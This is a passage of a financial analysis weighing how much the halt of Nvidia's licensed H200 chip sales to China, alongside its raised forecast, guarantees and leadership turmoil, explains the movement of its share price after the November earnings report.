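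Kress's announcement came after this decline, but earlier news about the H200 might have contributed to it. The shares fell 9.2% on November 5, within a day of the Reuters report that about 600,000 of the chips were stuck in Hong Kong. However, EconoTimes gives no cause for that fall, and Nvidia was already dealing with the allegations about Huang.

### Why the price cannot isolate the China news

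Nvidia's licensed sales to China were small enough that even a full reaction to losing them would be hard to see in the share price. They contributed at most about six cents of the quarter's $2.68 in earnings per share, or 2.2%. Suppose investors expected before the call that these sales would continue indefinitely and grow with the rest of the business, then decided afterward that the sales would never resume. If investors valued those earnings like Nvidia's others, the shares should have fallen by at most 2.2%, or about $3.50.

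Nvidia's stock fell about $4.50 a share on November 18, and the halt could have been large enough to cause most of that loss. But few investors were probably counting on permanent sales that Nvidia itself left out of its forecasts, so a more realistic estimate of the halt's effect is well under 2.2%.

Nvidia's shares routinely move by more than that after results. Option prices, which reflect how much traders expect a share to move, implied a change of 7% to 8.5% in either direction, according to Phillips. The site had calculated that 8.5% was twice the average move after the previous eight reports. The 2.9% fall was therefore smaller than usual, and an effect of 1% or 2% would not be visible in it.

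Investors had also accepted the same assumption about China in August, when Nvidia's shares were up 7% before the market opened the next day, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻. The comparison applies only to the forecast, because Nvidia was still shipping H200s at the time.

Investors learned from Kress's disclosure that as much as 36% of the amount by which revenue beat the consensus came from a business that had ended. This could have hurt the shares indirectly, because someone who had bought at 4:25 p.m. on the size of the beat might have thought less of it after the call. But the shares rose during the call, so it is unlikely that many people reacted that way at once.

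Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028, the year ending in January 2028, from 70% to about 75%. According to Wheatley, one of investors' main questions before the earnings call was whether Kress would abandon the 70% figure. Kress based the increase on the strength of demand and on customers' data center readiness and ability to raise money, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and partial transcript of the call.

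The new forecast also starts from a higher base. Before the results, analysts' estimates implied fiscal 2027 revenue of about $412 billion, which 70% growth would have taken to $700 billion. If Nvidia meets its fourth-quarter outlook, the base will be $424 billion, and 75% growth would take it to $742 billion. The difference of about $42 billion is more than four times a year of licensed Hopper sales at the October quarter's pace.

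Oreskovic's 4:38 p.m. story included the higher forecast, so some investors had probably acted on it before Kress began to speak. That makes it harder to tell how much of the shares' later rise was due to the forecast.

Nvidia had $118 billion of guarantees outstanding, according to 东方财富网. A guarantee is a promise to pay if someone else fails to. Some of these guarantees cover neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI computing power, and take effect only under certain conditions. Nvidia also had $390 billion of purchase commitments.

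Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees are about as large as its revenue for the whole quarter. This does not mean that Nvidia expects to lose that much, but a loss of only 2% would cost it about $2.4 billion, more than it could have earned in profit from the quarter's licensed sales. Neoclouds are most likely to fail if demand for AI computing falls, which would also hurt Nvidia's own sales. The guarantees therefore gave investors worried about the AI boom a much better reason to sell than the loss of Chinese revenue did.

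The forecast of lower gross margins was another reason to sell, although Kress had given the same range in August. Hours after Huang said he would be willing to return, Jones also told investors at the start of the call that the board did not intend to bring him back.

The 31.5% rise after the board brought Huang back suggests that investors cared much more about leadership than about licensed chips. But the rise is an imperfect measure of this, because the shares had fallen sharply just beforehand. Huang was also the best-known advocate of selling to China, so part of the rise could reflect hopes that he would revive those sales.

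### What analysts asked on the call

Published accounts of the call do not identify an analyst who asked about the halt. 东方财富网's summary for Chinese readers lists the main points under five headings but leaves out both the $2.4 billion and the end of shipments, though those readers had more reason than most to care about them.

Another investor concern was whether a change in US policy after the Democrats' gains in the November elections could bring an AI downturn in 2028. Kress answered that demand from AI agents would continue and that computing power remained in short supply. Management expressed confidence in long-term prices and margins but did not rule out adjusting prices in response to competition. Kerravala reports that Kress was also asked about keeping staff after Huang's departure and replied that "there are diverse opinions" among employees.

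Jones had also said that he and Kress would not take questions about Huang's resignation or the continuing investigation, which covers possible breaches of export controls. Analysts therefore could not expect to learn from them whether the halt was connected to the investigation.

### What analysts wrote

Several comments from around this time look like verdicts on the halt but were about something else:

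| Who | When | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mizuho, a Japanese bank | Before the results | Cut its price target from $250 to $220, citing management |
| Jefferies | By November 17 | Possible revenue losses from the remote-access rule |
| Zeus Kerravala, technology analyst | November 19 | Whether Nvidia can operate without Huang |
| Jay Goldberg, Seaport Research | November 20 | Funds selling the shares because of the turmoil |
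| David Miller, Catalyst Funds | November 20 | Leadership, investigations, demand and deliveries |

Mizuho's reduced target was still about 42% above the November 17 close, so Mizuho considered the shares undervalued even after accounting for the management problem. It lowered the target before Nvidia made its announcement, so the cut could not have been a reaction to it.

Technology analyst Dan Ives emphasized demand for Nvidia's products, while Morningstar's Brian Colello focused on uncertainty over its leadership. Both can be right, since a company can have more orders than it can fill even if its choice of chief executive is unsettled.

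Kerravala made the same distinction, concluding that Nvidia had made a convincing case that it could carry out its existing plans without Huang but had yet to show who would choose its direction after that. He noted that the October quarter had ended before Huang left, so its results could not show how well Nvidia would carry out those plans without him, and the raised forecast was better evidence.

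Goldberg and Miller explained why the shares had kept falling after strong results. Goldberg told MarketWatch that fund managers who had held Nvidia as a "safety stock" were "rotating out". He expected the price to stabilize the following week, but thought nobody would rush to buy until the company named a chief executive. Miller thought the shares could fall further. He wanted clarity about the investigations and permanent leadership, as well as continued strong demand and deliveries, before he would trust a recovery. Neither mentioned licensed sales in the remarks MarketWatch published.

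The Reuters story on the halt quotes no analyst either. An analyst whose model followed Nvidia's guidance would have had nothing to cut, because the previous forecast had also included nothing for China. The natural change on November 17 was to raise estimates for the quarter to January and for fiscal 2028. A few analysts may have added their own figure for China and then quietly removed it, but the removal would be hard to see in estimates that were rising for other reasons.

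### The case that the sales were too small to value

On this reading, investors were right to pay little attention to the licensed chip sales and to treat the $2.4 billion as a windfall. The chips made up about 2% of revenue, Nvidia had never promised more of them, and governments in two countries could stop the sales at any time.

Kress's remarks about the rental market also support this view. According to 东方财富网, she said that customers renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price, and that every large cloud company and neocloud that Nvidia supplies was using all its Nvidia capacity. If older chips are that scarce, Nvidia might be able to find other buyers for the H200s that China will not take. But a company may pay high rent to keep Hoppers that are already running and still prefer Vera Rubin for its next data center.

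Technopolis News took a less relaxed view, writing that Nvidia would rather "absorb a multibillion-dollar hit" than test Washington's patience. A year of sales at the October quarter's pace would have been worth several billion dollars, a little over 1% of the company's forecast annual revenue of about $742 billion.

Investors had some reason to pay attention to the China sales despite their small size, because the October quarter was the first evidence that Nvidia could sell H200s there on a meaningful scale. An investor who had hoped that sales would grow from $2.4 billion to $5 billion or $10 billion a quarter lost more from the halt than the current revenue suggests.

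### The case that Nvidia is giving up a large market

The opposing view is based on that possible growth. Huang had long warned that if Nvidia left China, it would lose a large market and strengthen its rivals. His warnings are a reason to worry about the halt, though he made them well before it happened.

Huang estimated in November 2025 that the Chinese market was worth $50 billion a year, which would be almost 7% of Nvidia's forecast revenue for fiscal 2028. The halt's effect on the share price depends on how much it changed Nvidia's chance of winning that market. If it reduced the chance by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, or 0.7% of forecast revenue. The loss could be much larger if the Chinese market has grown since Huang's estimate, but most investors probably thought the chance was low even before the halt.

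Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. If he is right, Chinese chipmakers were going to get most of their home market even if Nvidia kept shipping, and the halt gave them only the orders for Nvidia chips that Beijing had still been allowing. Some of those customers might rent Nvidia chips abroad, where the rules allow it, instead of buying Chinese ones.

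On November 17, internet stocks in Hong Kong weakened while chip stocks surged, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻. This would make sense if traders thought that tighter American controls would hurt China's buyers of computing power and help its chipmakers. The previous day's remote-access rule is a more likely cause than Kress's remarks, which came more than half a day after trading in Hong Kong had ended.

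If stronger Chinese rivals do take sales from Nvidia in other countries, the effect will probably take years to appear in its accounts. Analysts usually set price targets for about 12 months ahead, so those who left theirs unchanged in November were not necessarily rejecting Huang's argument. Even a serious long-term loss might hardly change what they expected the shares to be worth in a year.
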